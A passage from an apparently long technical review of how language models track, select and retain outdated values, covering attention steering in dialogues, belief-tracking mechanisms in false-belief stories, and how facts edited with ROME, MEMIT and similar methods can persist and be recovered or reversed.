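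A further test kept the wording fixed and changed only where the outdated remark appeared. Moving it from 20 or more messages before the question to 8 or fewer raised the share of Qwen's answers that gave the old value from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o never gave the old value in either position. In a more varied set of dialogues covering six subjects, the same move raised Qwen's share from 21.7% to 27.8% and made no clear difference for Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating an outdated value near the question can therefore lead some small models to answer with it, even when the text correctly labels it as outdated.

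Clarifying in the question that later mentions of earlier choices were not updates improved GPT-4o's accuracy on the ambiguous dialogues from 79.7% to 88.7%, but lowered Qwen's from 12.3% to 7.3%. The clarification may have made Qwen attend more to the earlier choices, much as Wang and Sun's instruction to forget caused errors to cluster around that instruction.

### Redirecting attention to the current value

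If the current value is available and attention favours the old ones, changing the attention scores should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues changed these scores at the last position of the prompt, in 8 to 32 selected heads. They added $\beta$ to the scores of the current value's tokens and subtracted it from those of the old values' tokens, which multiplies the ratio of current-value to old-value attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In five models, they chose $\beta$ for each prompt so that the current value received a set multiple of the old values' attention. In the two larger Qwen models, they used one fixed $\beta$.

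| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Old-value errors corrected | Correct answers lost | Accuracy with a written reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.5% | 95.2% | 678 of 711 | 2 of 158 | 99.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.7% | 93.1% | 514 of 541 | 0 of 266 | 68.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 88.6% | 395 of 467 | 0 of 400 | 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.4% | 81.4% | 564 of 674 | 1 of 52 | 98.4% |
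| Gemma-2-9B | 47.1% | 91.9% | 407 of 455 | 0 of 452 | 82.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (fixed) | 37.6% | 68.9% | 208 of 487 | 0 of 361 | 88.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (fixed) | 40.5% | 41.7% | 13 of 491 | 6 of 389 | 98.5% |

The adjustable version corrected most errors and made almost none of the correct answers wrong. Applying it to random heads or random tokens did not improve accuracy, and reversing it made the models perform worse.

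Changing the model's attention is of limited use as a practical repair, because a program must first find the current value in the dialogue, using rules written for these particular templates, and could then simply print the answer. Having the program write the value into the prompt as a reminder instead (last column) worked better for the Qwen and Mistral models and worse for Llama and Gemma. All the questions also asked for the current value. The change in attention would probably worsen answers to questions that need the old value, such as "What did I choose first?"

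The experiment shows that attention at the last position can control which value the model gives, but it is weaker evidence about what causes the errors. Redirecting attention corrected 395 of Llama-3.1-8B's 467 old-value errors, even though that model had shown no clear difference in attention between its errors and its correct answers. A strong enough change to attention can evidently correct an error that arose in some other way.

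### Where recent models stand

Newer models that reason at length before answering usually give the current value in simple cases. Guo and colleagues wrote 36 prompts in which a record, such as a delivery route or storage locker, has 256 old identifiers before the current one. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34 correctly. GPT-4o, which could write only one sentence of reasoning, gave an old identifier for 32.

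Wang and Sun's version remained difficult for longer. Their data release page, *PI-LLM Bench*, by giantfish-fly, lists GPT-5 and Grok-4 among the models that fail when asked to report up to 46 variables at once. This is compatible with GPT-5's perfect score, which came from prompts that asked about only one variable.

Recent models also handle updates that affect a decision. In 24 scenarios, a model had to book venues or schedule sessions after the user revised, overrode or withdrew earlier requirements. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining replies were incomplete, missing or in an invalid format, and none clearly chose a wrong action.

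Long chains of dependent changes are much harder. Guo and colleagues wrote 40 logs for a warehouse or a software release system, with 16 slots that each hold one item. Each operation cycles the contents of two, three or four slots, and only some of the listed operations take effect. After 2,048 operations, the model has to name the item in one slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on 9 of the 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 was right on 18, wrong on 13, and reached its output limit on the other 9. Both answered all 40 questions correctly when the prompt listed the final contents of the slots.

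The paper presents these as old-value errors. All of Opus's wrong answers did name an item that had been in the slot before, but this is weak evidence because nearly any wrong answer would do the same. With only 16 items and so many moves, almost every item will have been in almost every slot at some point.

The models' written reasoning suggests that they make mistakes while tracing the log, rather than picking an outdated value out of a list. In all 31 of its completed answers, Opus traced the slot's contents backwards through the log. In one that Guo and colleagues checked, it followed 210 moves correctly, then misread a cycle and ended up with the wrong item. If a trace takes 200 steps, an error rate of 0.3% per step would leave about 55% of the answers correct, close to Opus's 18 of 31. As with Dai and Fan's object swaps, the model has to compute the current value because no single line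 states which item is in the slot.

Selection may still contribute to the errors, because each step requires finding the latest earlier operation that affected the slot. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on all four pilot logs, but it answered all four correctly when the researchers removed the irrelevant operations and kept the full chain of necessary ones. It also answered all four correctly when an accurate list of the slots' contents appeared before the last 512 operations. Both changes reduce the number of superseded operations the model has to search, but four logs are too few for a firm conclusion.

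In another version of the logs, an operation could be "pending" and take effect only when a later line confirmed it. Opus was right on 12 of 17 such logs and on 16 of 17 matched logs that stated each change where it happened. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model that the researchers used to check their labels, gave the correct state for all 50 dialogues it read. GPT-4o had already answered every question in that set correctly, so this result is little evidence of how Astra would do on the long logs. The models had no tools in the log experiment. If they had been allowed to run code, they could have replayed the operations with a short program. An agent could also keep a separate record of the current state, but its entries can become outdated too, a problem that benchmarks such as *StaleBench* (2026) measure.

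## How do models keep an outdated belief apart from the current fact?

Some questions require a value that the text has since replaced, even though keeping that value may lead to old-value errors. Suppose Ben sees the key in the drawer and leaves the room, and Ana then moves the key to the jar. The answer to "Where is the key?" is "the jar", but the answer to both "Where was it before?" and "Where will Ben look for it?" is "the drawer". A model that had discarded the old location could only guess at the last two answers, and it processes the story before it can tell which question will follow.

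Psychologists use stories like this, called false-belief tasks, to test whether children can tell apart what someone believes and what is true. Experiments with simplified versions suggest that language models leave both values where the text stated them and use the question to select one.

### Three lookbacks

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote stories in which two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must answer questions such as "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?", or reply "unknown" if the character couldn't know. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers.

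The researchers found that the model repeatedly uses a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two places. One copy, the address, sits next to content at an earlier token, and the other, the pointer, sits at a later token where the model will need that content. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the content forward.

The reference information here consists of ordering IDs, which label a word as the first or second character, object or drink in the story, whatever the word is. The model answers the question about Bob's bottle in four steps:

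1. In layers 20 to 34, the states at "Bob" and "bottle" encode that these are the first character and the first object.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the state at "beer" holds copies of both labels, along with its own label as the first drink.
3. The question brings the labels for Bob and the bottle to the final token. The *binding lookback* matches them with the copies at "beer" and retrieves the label "first drink", but not yet the word.
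4. Between layers 52 and 56, the *answer lookback* uses that label to find "beer" and fetch the word itself.

The best evidence for the last step comes from patching the final token. In one story, the drinks were beer and then coffee, and the correct answer was coffee. In another, with different drinks, the correct answer was the first drink, tea. When Prakash and colleagues copied the final token's state from the second story into the first after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is correct in neither story. At those layers, the state must have carried something like "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the story it was reading.

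The researchers tested the binding lookback by swapping the order of a story's two sentences, which keeps the words but changes their labels. Copying the states at the two drinks from the swapped version into the original changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer", most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Copying the states at the characters and containers had this effect only if the researchers also held the states at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the new labels reached both the pointer and the address, so the two still matched.

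A third lookback, the *visibility lookback*, handles what one character can see. If the text includes a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should also know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model creates a label for this sentence, and that later tokens use the label to retrieve information about Carla. They copied states from a story where one character could see the other into a story where that character could not. Copying the states of the visibility sentence changed the answer at layers 10 to 23, and copying those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when they copied both, as expected if a pointer has to match an address. The experiments don't establish exactly what this lookback retrieves, though it may be Carla's ordering ID.

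Nothing replaces the beer or the coffee in these stories, so the lookbacks show how a model finds what a particular character believes, but not how it handles an outdated belief. Prakash and colleagues found signs of the same lookbacks on BigToM, a benchmark that includes false-belief stories. But they could repeat only some of the experiments there, and the model encoded the information in different directions of the residual stream.

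### Is the stored value marked as someone's belief?

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." A model could keep the two colours apart by storing "blue" with a tag, such as "blue, according to Anna". Or it could store both colours in the same untagged form and use the question to determine which one to read.

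The researchers first searched the state at the colour word for a small component that controls the answer. A component they had trained to change answers about Anna's belief also changed answers about reality, with 87 to 95% of its original effect in three model families. The models therefore seem to store believed and real colours in the same form, though a tag could still be in another part of the state.

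A second experiment tested the alternatives more directly. Given the text about Anna's cup, a model usually completes "The cup is" with the real colour, red. Steele and colleagues took a component of the final token's state from a text about someone's belief about another object, such as that a bowl is green, and inserted it at the final token of "The cup is". The answer should become "green" if the component carried a tagged value, or "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, if it only selected what kind of value to read. The answer became "blue" in every case. Inserting a component from a text about reality likewise changed answers about Anna's belief to "red".

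They call this component a router. The routers for belief and reality are largely separate, since each had at most 28% of its usual effect when applied to the other kind of question. The models also rely on these routers in ordinary processing. Removing the belief router from OLMo-2-7B reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

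The model seems to keep some mark of whose colour each value is. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a linear probe at the colour word distinguished believed colours from real ones perfectly, which is unsurprising because "Anna believes" comes before "blue". The texts also presented belief and reality in random order, so the router couldn't have selected a colour by position alone, and something in the earlier states must distinguish the two statements. Plausibly, the component that determines the colour doesn't encode the owner, and the owner works more like an address for the question to match. Steele and colleagues think that their router may correspond to the pointer in a lookback, but they haven't tested this.

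### When the belief is out of date

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) uses the stories most similar to the one about Ben and the key. In one, Alice sees a food truck on one street and drives off before its owner moves it to another street. In the matched version, Alice watches the move. The question is where Alice would go to find the truck.

Patching one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct revealed two largely separate groups of heads. The first group, mainly in layers 29 to 35, signals whether Alice's belief differs from the current state of the world. The second, mainly in layers 36 to 46, retrieves the location.

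They then computed the average difference between the final token's states in the two kinds of story and subtracted a multiple of it in the stories where Alice misses the move. Before this change, the retrieval heads gave 11.5% of their attention to the old location and 3.5% to the current one; afterwards, the current location received more. Adding the same multiple in the stories where Alice sees the move shifted attention to the old location. The signal therefore helps determine which location the model looks up.

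The answers changed much less than the attention. When Alice had missed the move, accuracy fell only from 97% to 94%. When she had seen it, accuracy fell from 93% to 64%, while a random change of the same size lowered it to 86%. Restoring the retrieval heads' original queries undid 21% of the shift in answer scores when Alice had missed the move and 58% when she had seen it, so other routes also contribute to the shift.

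The signal is not specific to beliefs. Many of the same heads also mattered when a photograph showed the truck in its old place, and when a line of Python code copied a list before the original changed. When used to adjust the heads, a direction computed from the photograph stories shifted answers about beliefs at least as much as a direction computed from the belief stories. So the model may have a general way to distinguish an earlier version of something from the current one.

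The outdated location always came first in these stories, so the signal could just mean "choose the first location". The code experiments are evidence against this, because the heads still affected the answer when its position was the same in both programs.

### Re-reading the source

Models may answer "Where was the key before?", which is about an earlier time, in much the same way as they answer a question about someone's belief. In a companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), Steele and colleagues gave an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a belief, a hypothetical situation or the past. They trained a component to select the colour for one kind of context and applied it to the others. On a scale where a random component scores 0 and a component trained on the context being tested scores 100, it scored 71 to 89 in three small models. These texts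 stated which context each colour belonged to, whereas in the key story the model has to infer from Ana's move that the drawer is the key's earlier location.

The same paper ran a test close to the one described earlier for two values at one position. Each text ended with a neutral mention such as "Consider the cup", where linear probes in Qwen2.5-3B recovered the real colour with 96% accuracy and the other colour with 94%. The two statements came in random order, so the state must have encoded which colour was which. But when the text described two objects, probes at the mention of one could read the other's colours almost as well, and the small gap in accuracy disappeared after about 16 filler sentences. The state therefore seems to hold the colours in the recent text more than the history of one cup, and the researchers conclude that the model rereads the value from its source when needed.

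*(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025), a blog report by Harshil Kamdar, supports this conclusion for conversations. In the experiment, simulated users accepted, rejected or expressed uncertainty about 121 claims, such as the myth that cracking knuckles causes arthritis. The conversation then moved to other topics for several turns before the user asked a neutral question about the claim. At the end of the user's last message, a probe on a compressed version of Qwen3-8B identified the user's belief 81.7% of the time, and another probe identified whether the claim was true 78.3% of the time.

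Kamdar then blocked that final position from attending to the user's first message and retrained the probes. Accuracy on the user's belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, while accuracy on the truth of the claim stayed above 80%. The tokens in between had evidently passed on little information about the belief that the probe could read. With Ding's corrected statements, by contrast, later text passed on the old value's influence in most models.

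The contrast between the two probes is weaker evidence that the model keeps belief and fact apart. The model can recall from its weights whether a popular myth is true, without using the user's first message. The users never changed their minds. Kamdar also tried to change the model's replies by altering its states, but the results were inconclusive.

### Does the model believe both?

The evidence doesn't show that a model believes both "drawer" and "jar" just because it can produce both. A file can list two dated addresses for a person without implying that the person lives at both. Similarly, the stored value "drawer" may not count as a claim about where the key is now until a question selects it.

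Models separate some outdated information from current facts before they read the question, though. The remove tag marks an object as soon as the model reads that it was removed. Models also default to reality. In the texts about Anna's cup, they completed "The cup is" with the real colour at least 75% of the time, although the phrase mentions neither belief nor reality.

A model may also select a value for one purpose without changing the value it uses for others. Steele and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule for sorting coloured objects between two people. One component changed the colour the model reported in every case but never changed who received the object, which a different component controlled. The separation was less clean in Falcon3-3B, where the first component changed the recipient 49% of the time. A single answer about the key's location is therefore weak evidence for which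 location the model would use when reasoning or acting.

### Less orderly stories

All these experiments used short, templated texts, and most examined models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues included a 405-billion-parameter model, but they analysed only stories that the models answered correctly, so their results show how successful selection works and give little evidence about why it fails.

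Some models fail to keep the two apart. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested OLMo 2 13B on stories such as one where Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out. Before the later stages of its training, the model was fairly good at reporting where an item started and ended up. But when the text continued with "Marta thinks", it favoured the old location, even though Marta had moved the wine. This mistake was more likely when David had missed the move. Both locations were available to the model, but it seems to have applied David's outdated belief to Marta.

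Models also struggle with more complicated stories. When Prakash and colleagues added a third character, container and drink, none of the three models they tested could consistently work out who knew what from statements about visibility. Sahin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o answered only 9% of questions correctly on stories selected to be difficult. They note that they haven't tested repeated changes to a belief, as when Ben sees the second of four moves and misses the rest. In that case, a model would have to select one old location from several.

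## Does editing a fact in the weights remove the old one?

An engineer can nearly always change a model's answer to a targeted question by editing a few of its weight matrices, instead of training it on documents that state the new fact. However, researchers have often recovered the old answer from edited models, sometimes without the original weights. Edits therefore seem to override old facts without fully removing them, though how they do this is less clear.

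### How ROME changes a fact

The best-known editing methods are ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, and MEMIT, their extension of it to many facts at once. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which look for the weights that matter most for a fact and change only those. They treat a matrix $W$ in a feed-forward block as a store that maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $Wk$. These keys and values are separate from the ones in attention. *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that, at the last token of a subject's name, the key encodes the subject and the value encodes knowledge about it.

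Suppose an engineer wants a model to answer that Marie Curie discovered krypton instead of radium. ROME does this in four steps:

1. It chooses a layer using causal tracing, a form of activation patching that shows where the model encodes such facts most strongly.
2. It records the key $k_*$ that the model produces at the end of "Marie Curie", averaged over several contexts.
3. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "krypton".
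4. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ returns $v_*$.

The formula for the last step is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,q^\top}{q^\top k_*}, \qquad q = C^{-1}k_*$$

Here $W'$ is the edited matrix and $Wk_*$ is the old value. $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over keys from ordinary text, so it reflects which directions are common among keys. Multiplying by its inverse gives $q$, a direction that lets the edit change the output for Marie Curie's key while changing the outputs for other keys as little as possible. The change has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

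Applying the edited matrix to the key gives $W'k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*) = v_*$, as intended. For any other key $k$, the output changes by $q^\top k / q^\top k_*$ times the difference between the new and old values. If $k$ is orthogonal to $q$, the output does not change.

### What the edit leaves in place

If $C$ were the identity matrix and the key had length 1, this would be the delta rule with $b = 1$, which can erase an old value completely. In general, though, $q$ and $k_*$ point in different directions. We can then split the key into a part along $q$ and a remainder $r$ at right angles to it:

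$$k_* = aq + r, \qquad W'k_* = aW'q + Wr$$

The edit doesn't change what the matrix returns for $r$. The matrix returns the new value for the subject's key only because the part along $q$ now contributes $v_* - Wr$, which cancels the old content in $Wr$ and adds the new. Some of the old association can therefore remain in the matrix that ROME edited. How much depends on the model and the fact.

The rest of the model is unchanged too. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that causal tracing identifies the most prominent location of a fact, not every place that contributes to it. Geva and colleagues found that several early feed-forward blocks contribute to recalling a fact, so the unedited ones may still add "radium". MEMIT spreads its change over several layers and, according to *ZeroUnlearn* (2026), solves a least-squares problem to find the changes for a large batch of facts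 together. It still leaves the other layers unchanged.

A prompt can also retrieve the old fact through a different key. The subject of "Radium was discovered by" is radium, so an edit at Marie Curie's key may barely affect the answer.

Related facts also have their own keys, and together they may imply the old answer. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) tested this by using AlphaEdit to change Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny in Llama-3-8B. AlphaEdit is a successor to MEMIT that restricts the change to directions meant to leave other facts alone. The edit succeeded completely by the standard test. But of 100 chains of related questions, such as which house Harry belongs to and then which school has that house, 80 still led to Hogwarts.

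Their measure, Indirect Fact Recovery, compares the strength of each chain before and after the edit. For chain $i$, with $n_i$ questions, let $R_i$ be the product of the probabilities that the original model gives the original answer at each step, and $R'_i$ the same product for the edited model. Then

$$\mathrm{IFR} = \frac{\sum_i (R'_i/R_i)/\sqrt{n_i}}{\sum_i 1/\sqrt{n_i}}$$

A score of 1 means the chains are as strong as before the edit, and shorter chains count for more. In the Harry Potter case, the scores were 0.20 for the direct question, 0.81 for two-step chains and 0.40 for five-step chains. The paper gives an overall score of 0.78, but its values for each chain length average about 0.63 under this formula.

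The score measures whether the edit also changed related facts, so a high score doesn't show that the model still stores the old fact. If an edit completely erased "Harry attended Hogwarts" but left his house unchanged, the model could still deduce the school. Some related facts should also stay the same after a real update. When a country elects a new president, it is still true that the previous one once held the office.

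A low score can also indicate damage. Across 1,406 chains on Llama-3-8B, ROME scored 0.13, MEMIT 0.55 and AlphaEdit 0.51. However, ROME also preserved related facts less well, scoring 0.69 against 0.86 for MEMIT and 0.89 for AlphaEdit. If each link in a chain kept 69% of its strength, two-step chains would keep about 47%, but after ROME edits they kept only 12%. The preservation score leaves out facts about the edited subject, so ROME probably does most of its damage there. This fits ROME's design, in which the key identifies the subject, so a new value can disturb everything the model retrieves about that subject.

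Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in *The Tokens Remember*. After an edit or deletion, 38.6% of alternative forms of the same input still produced the original answer, and preventing this changed more neighbouring facts.

### Old answers in hidden states and under other prompts

Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave early evidence in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* that old facts can be recovered after an edit. They used ROME to make GPT-J give a meaningless reply in place of a fact it knew, then took candidate answers from the model's intermediate hidden states. The supposedly deleted answer was among 20 candidates for 38% of facts, and a single guess was enough for 18%. Rephrasing the question and sampling 20 answers recovered 29% without access to the hidden states.

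Patil and colleagues then changed the goal of the edit so that it also made the intermediate hidden states uninformative. Recovery from those states fell from 38% to 2.4%, but rephrasing the questions still recovered 28% of the answers. This defence was less effective with MEMIT, where recovery from hidden states fell only from 73% to 39%.

These edits were deletions. A further test replaced the fact with a false one, which is closer to an ordinary update. The old answer was among the 20 candidates about 99% of the time on CounterFact, a benchmark that pairs true facts with false alternatives. On zsRE, a set of questions and answers from Wikipedia, the rate was 21 to 45%, depending on how the researchers chose the candidates.

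The recovery rates would be more informative with a baseline. Hidden states that encode only that the answer is a language could produce a list of 20 common languages, which would often include the right one even if the model had never known the fact. Running the same procedure on facts the model never learned would show how many successes come from such guessing.

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, showed that edited models can also output the old answer. In their example, an edit changes the US president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct completes "The President of the United States is" correctly. But if the prompt first asks "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?", the model reverts to Biden. The researchers call this superficial editing.

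When the prompt began with an encyclopedia summary about the old answer, this model reverted to that answer in 55% of cases after ROME edits, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit. With a question like the one about Biden, it reverted in 35 to 38% of cases. Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases in which an edited model had already reverted, so these rates don't apply to edits in general.

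The prompts also contain the old answer, so part of the reversion may be contextual entrainment, the tendency to repeat a word from earlier in the text. One control would be to ask "Is Justin Trudeau the President of the U.S.?" If the edited model answered "Trudeau" about as often as it answered "Biden" after the original question, the reversion would not be evidence that the old fact survived in the weights.

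To locate the cause, Xie and colleagues copied hidden states from runs with the misleading opening into runs without it. Copying early-layer states at the last token of the subject made the new answer less likely, but the old answer still ranked below it. The opening therefore seems to interfere with the new fact at that position more than it restores the old one. Copying later-layer states at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more likely than the new one.

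They traced this second effect to particular attention heads in the later layers whose output favoured the old answer. Switching these heads off in Llama-3-8B-Instruct after ROME edits lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. The heads therefore account for only part of the reversion.

Xie and colleagues also found directions in these heads' output matrices that correspond to the old answer, and they conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. But a head that copies words from the prompt would need such directions too. The experiment doesn't show whether the heads retrieve "Biden" from the weights or copy it from the preceding question.

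### One mask for many edits

In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by bringing back old answers without mentioning them. They asked whether removing the same few weights would reverse many different edits. To find those weights, they trained a mask $K$, a grid of ones and zeros the same size as the edited matrix $W'$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $W' \odot K$, keeps the weights where $K$ is 1 and sets the others to zero.

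For ROME, a single mask was trained on 3,000 separate edits, each with its own edited matrix. Training rewarded the mask for making the old answer more likely than the new one, removing few weights and keeping the model's outputs close to the original model's. The mask was then tested on 1,700 edits not used in training. The MEMIT experiment used 1,000 training edits and 1,000 test edits, and applied the mask to only one of the edited layers.

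| Method | Model | Weights removed from the matrix | Old answer preferred to new, unseen edits | Top prediction same as original model's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME | Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

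Without the mask, the edited models ranked the old answer above the new one in at most about 7% of cases. The ROME masks also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama-3.2-3B on ten kinds of fact that were absent from training, such as a new type of relation between a person and a place.

These results show that information about the old answers must come from the edited model, not from answers stored in the mask. The mask is the same for every fact, so it can't supply "radium" for one edit and "French" for another.

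A model that knew nothing about a fact would prefer the old answer to the new one about half the time, so 68% is a smaller effect than it seems. A match with the original model's top prediction is much less likely to happen by chance, but that prediction isn't always the correct answer. With MEMIT in GPT-2 XL, the top prediction matched in 78% of cases, although the model preferred the old answer to the new one in only 74%. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answers an average probability of just 4.5%. The mask therefore often restores the model's earlier behaviour, which may not have included stating the old fact.

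### Does the edit suppress the old fact by diverting attention?

Holmov and colleagues argue that ROME and MEMIT leave the old fact in the model and prevent it from surfacing. On their account, the edit writes an unusually strong signal into the residual stream at the subject. Attention in later layers then concentrates on this signal, which crowds out the old answer. (In long prompts, by contrast, attention can favour old values over the current one.)

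They support this by measuring how much each part of the model adds to an answer's score. In GPT-2 XL, the edited layer added 35 times as much to the new answer's score as it had to the old answer's before the edit. Later attention layers also added much more than usual, while later feed-forward blocks changed less. The mask removed most of the extra contribution from attention.

This evidence fits their account but doesn't establish it. Attention's contribution to an answer depends on both the attention weights and the vectors it copies. If an edit makes the vector at "Marie Curie" larger, that contribution will grow even if the attention weights stay the same. Ordinary recall also relies on attention to the subject's position, so the model should recall an edited fact the same way.

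The mask also doesn't test the role of attention separately. It changes the edited matrix, where the signal begins, so anything that depends on the signal should weaken too. A more direct experiment would leave the edited matrix intact and block the later attention from the answer position to the subject. If diverted attention alone suppresses the old fact, the old answer should return. If the model gives neither answer, attention carries the new fact, but there is no sign that it was suppressing the old one.

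A simpler explanation of the mask's success is that removing weights undoes the edit. ROME uses the same formula to edit different facts, and its edits may depend on many of the same entries of the matrix. A single mask could then disable most edits without revealing anything special about how they work. It could disable edits to unseen facts in the same way, so success on those facts doesn't rule out this explanation.

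Holmov and colleagues report that only 18% of the weights the mask removed had changed greatly, so the mask does more than cancel the largest parts of each edit. But setting the 30% of weights with the largest changes to zero also reversed more than 90% of edits. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7. We should expect this partial repair if the mask mainly disables the edit.

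They also applied the mask while ROME was making new edits, and its success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The weights the mask removes are therefore important for editing. Contrary to the paper's claim, they aren't strictly necessary, since more than a third of the edits still succeeded. Repeating the test with a random mask of the same size would show how much of the drop comes simply from damaging the matrix.

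The simpler explanation weakens the claim about attention more than the claim that the old fact survives. If disabling an edit brings back the old answer, the rest of the model, or the rest of the edited matrix, must still contain what is needed to produce it.

Holmov and colleagues further suggest that suppression explains why edits fail to spread to related facts. That doesn't follow, because the model stores Harry Potter's house separately from his school. An edit to his school could leave his house unchanged whether the edit suppressed the old school or erased it.

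### Reversing edits without the original weights

A method that involves no training gives clearer evidence that the old answer survives. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, used only the edited weights, with no information about which fact had changed. They broke the edited matrix into simple components:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Each component has an output direction $u_i$, an input direction $v_i$ and a strength $\sigma_i$, and the components in the sum are ordered from strongest to weakest. Because ROME has to make the new answer dominate, Youssef and colleagues expected the edit to lie mostly in the strongest components. They removed these and checked whether the edited model's next word then matched the original model's.

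Removing only the strongest component restored the original next word for 87% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, but for only 32% in GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B and 5% in Llama-3-8B. Removing up to 15 components raised the best results to about 94% for GPT-2 XL, 80% for GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5-7B. The difference between models fits how their edits are distributed across components. In GPT-2 XL, the strongest component pointed in almost the same direction as ROME's change (similarity 0.98). In Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only 0.20, and the next few components also carried parts of the edit.

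The earlier split of the key into two parts helps explain how this can work. If the edit is strong enough, the top component is nearly the same as the part of $W'$ that responds to $q$. Removing that component takes away the contribution $v_* - Wr$ and leaves $Wr$, the old content that the edit had been cancelling. The edited matrix may therefore supply part of the old answer, and other layers the rest. If $q$ and $k_*$ pointed in the same direction, $r$ would be zero and the old answer would have to come entirely from elsewhere.

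Removing strong components reverses every edit in the matrix. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed some edits while keeping others. They edited 100 facts in each model and chose 50 to reverse. Their method weakens selected entries within the strongest components, with the answers the model gives when those components are removed as the target. It therefore requires a list of the facts to reverse, but not their original answers.

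The table shows results on CounterFact for rephrased versions of the edited prompts. The first two percentage columns show how often the model's next word for the chosen facts matched the original model's. The last column shows how often its next word for the other 50 facts still matched the edited model's.

| Method | Model | Chosen facts match original, before reversal | Chosen facts match original, after reversal | Other facts match edited model |
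|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 21% | 96% | 74% |
| ROME | Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 90% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 28% | 76% | 84% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 24% | 62% | 70% |
| MEMIT | Llama-3-8B | 21% | 59% | 55% |

Selective reversal worked less well for MEMIT in most cases, probably because MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers. Jiang and colleagues also tried editing the chosen facts back towards the same target answers. On CounterFact, this reversed a similar share of facts to their own method in most settings and kept more of the other edits. On zsRE, their own method usually kept more of the other edits.

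Which of the two methods is better matters little for the question of persistence, because both took their target answers from the edited model, and those answers often matched the original ones. The old facts had persisted through 100 edits well enough for the researchers to restore many of them separately.

However, all these reversals change the weights. They show that the information needed for the old answer is still there, but it may not affect the edited model's answers in normal use, for example if the model answers "krypton" under every ordinary phrasing. They are even weaker evidence that the model still represents the old fact as true.

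### Methods that aim to remove the old fact

Some editing methods are designed to make a model forget the old fact before it learns the new one. *Surgical Knowledge Rewrite in Compact LLMs* (2025) describes a two-stage version that uses IA³, a technique that trains small vectors to rescale a model's activations. The model gave the new fact 98.5% of the time, and the reported forgetting rate for the old fact was 96%. But the paper says that the original fact "remains latent" and that the model could still recall it when a user explicitly confirmed it.

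This is unsurprising, because IA³ leaves the original weights unchanged. Removing the added vectors would restore the original model exactly. The 96% figure measures how rarely the model gives the old answer, not whether the old information is gone.

Other methods keep the old fact by design. WISE, which *Investigating Model Editing for Unlearning in Large Language Models* also tested, stores edits in a separate side memory to protect the model's main memory. This would not satisfy someone who wants private information deleted, but it may be enough for an engineer who wants to correct an outdated answer, especially since the model may still need the old fact to answer questions about the past.

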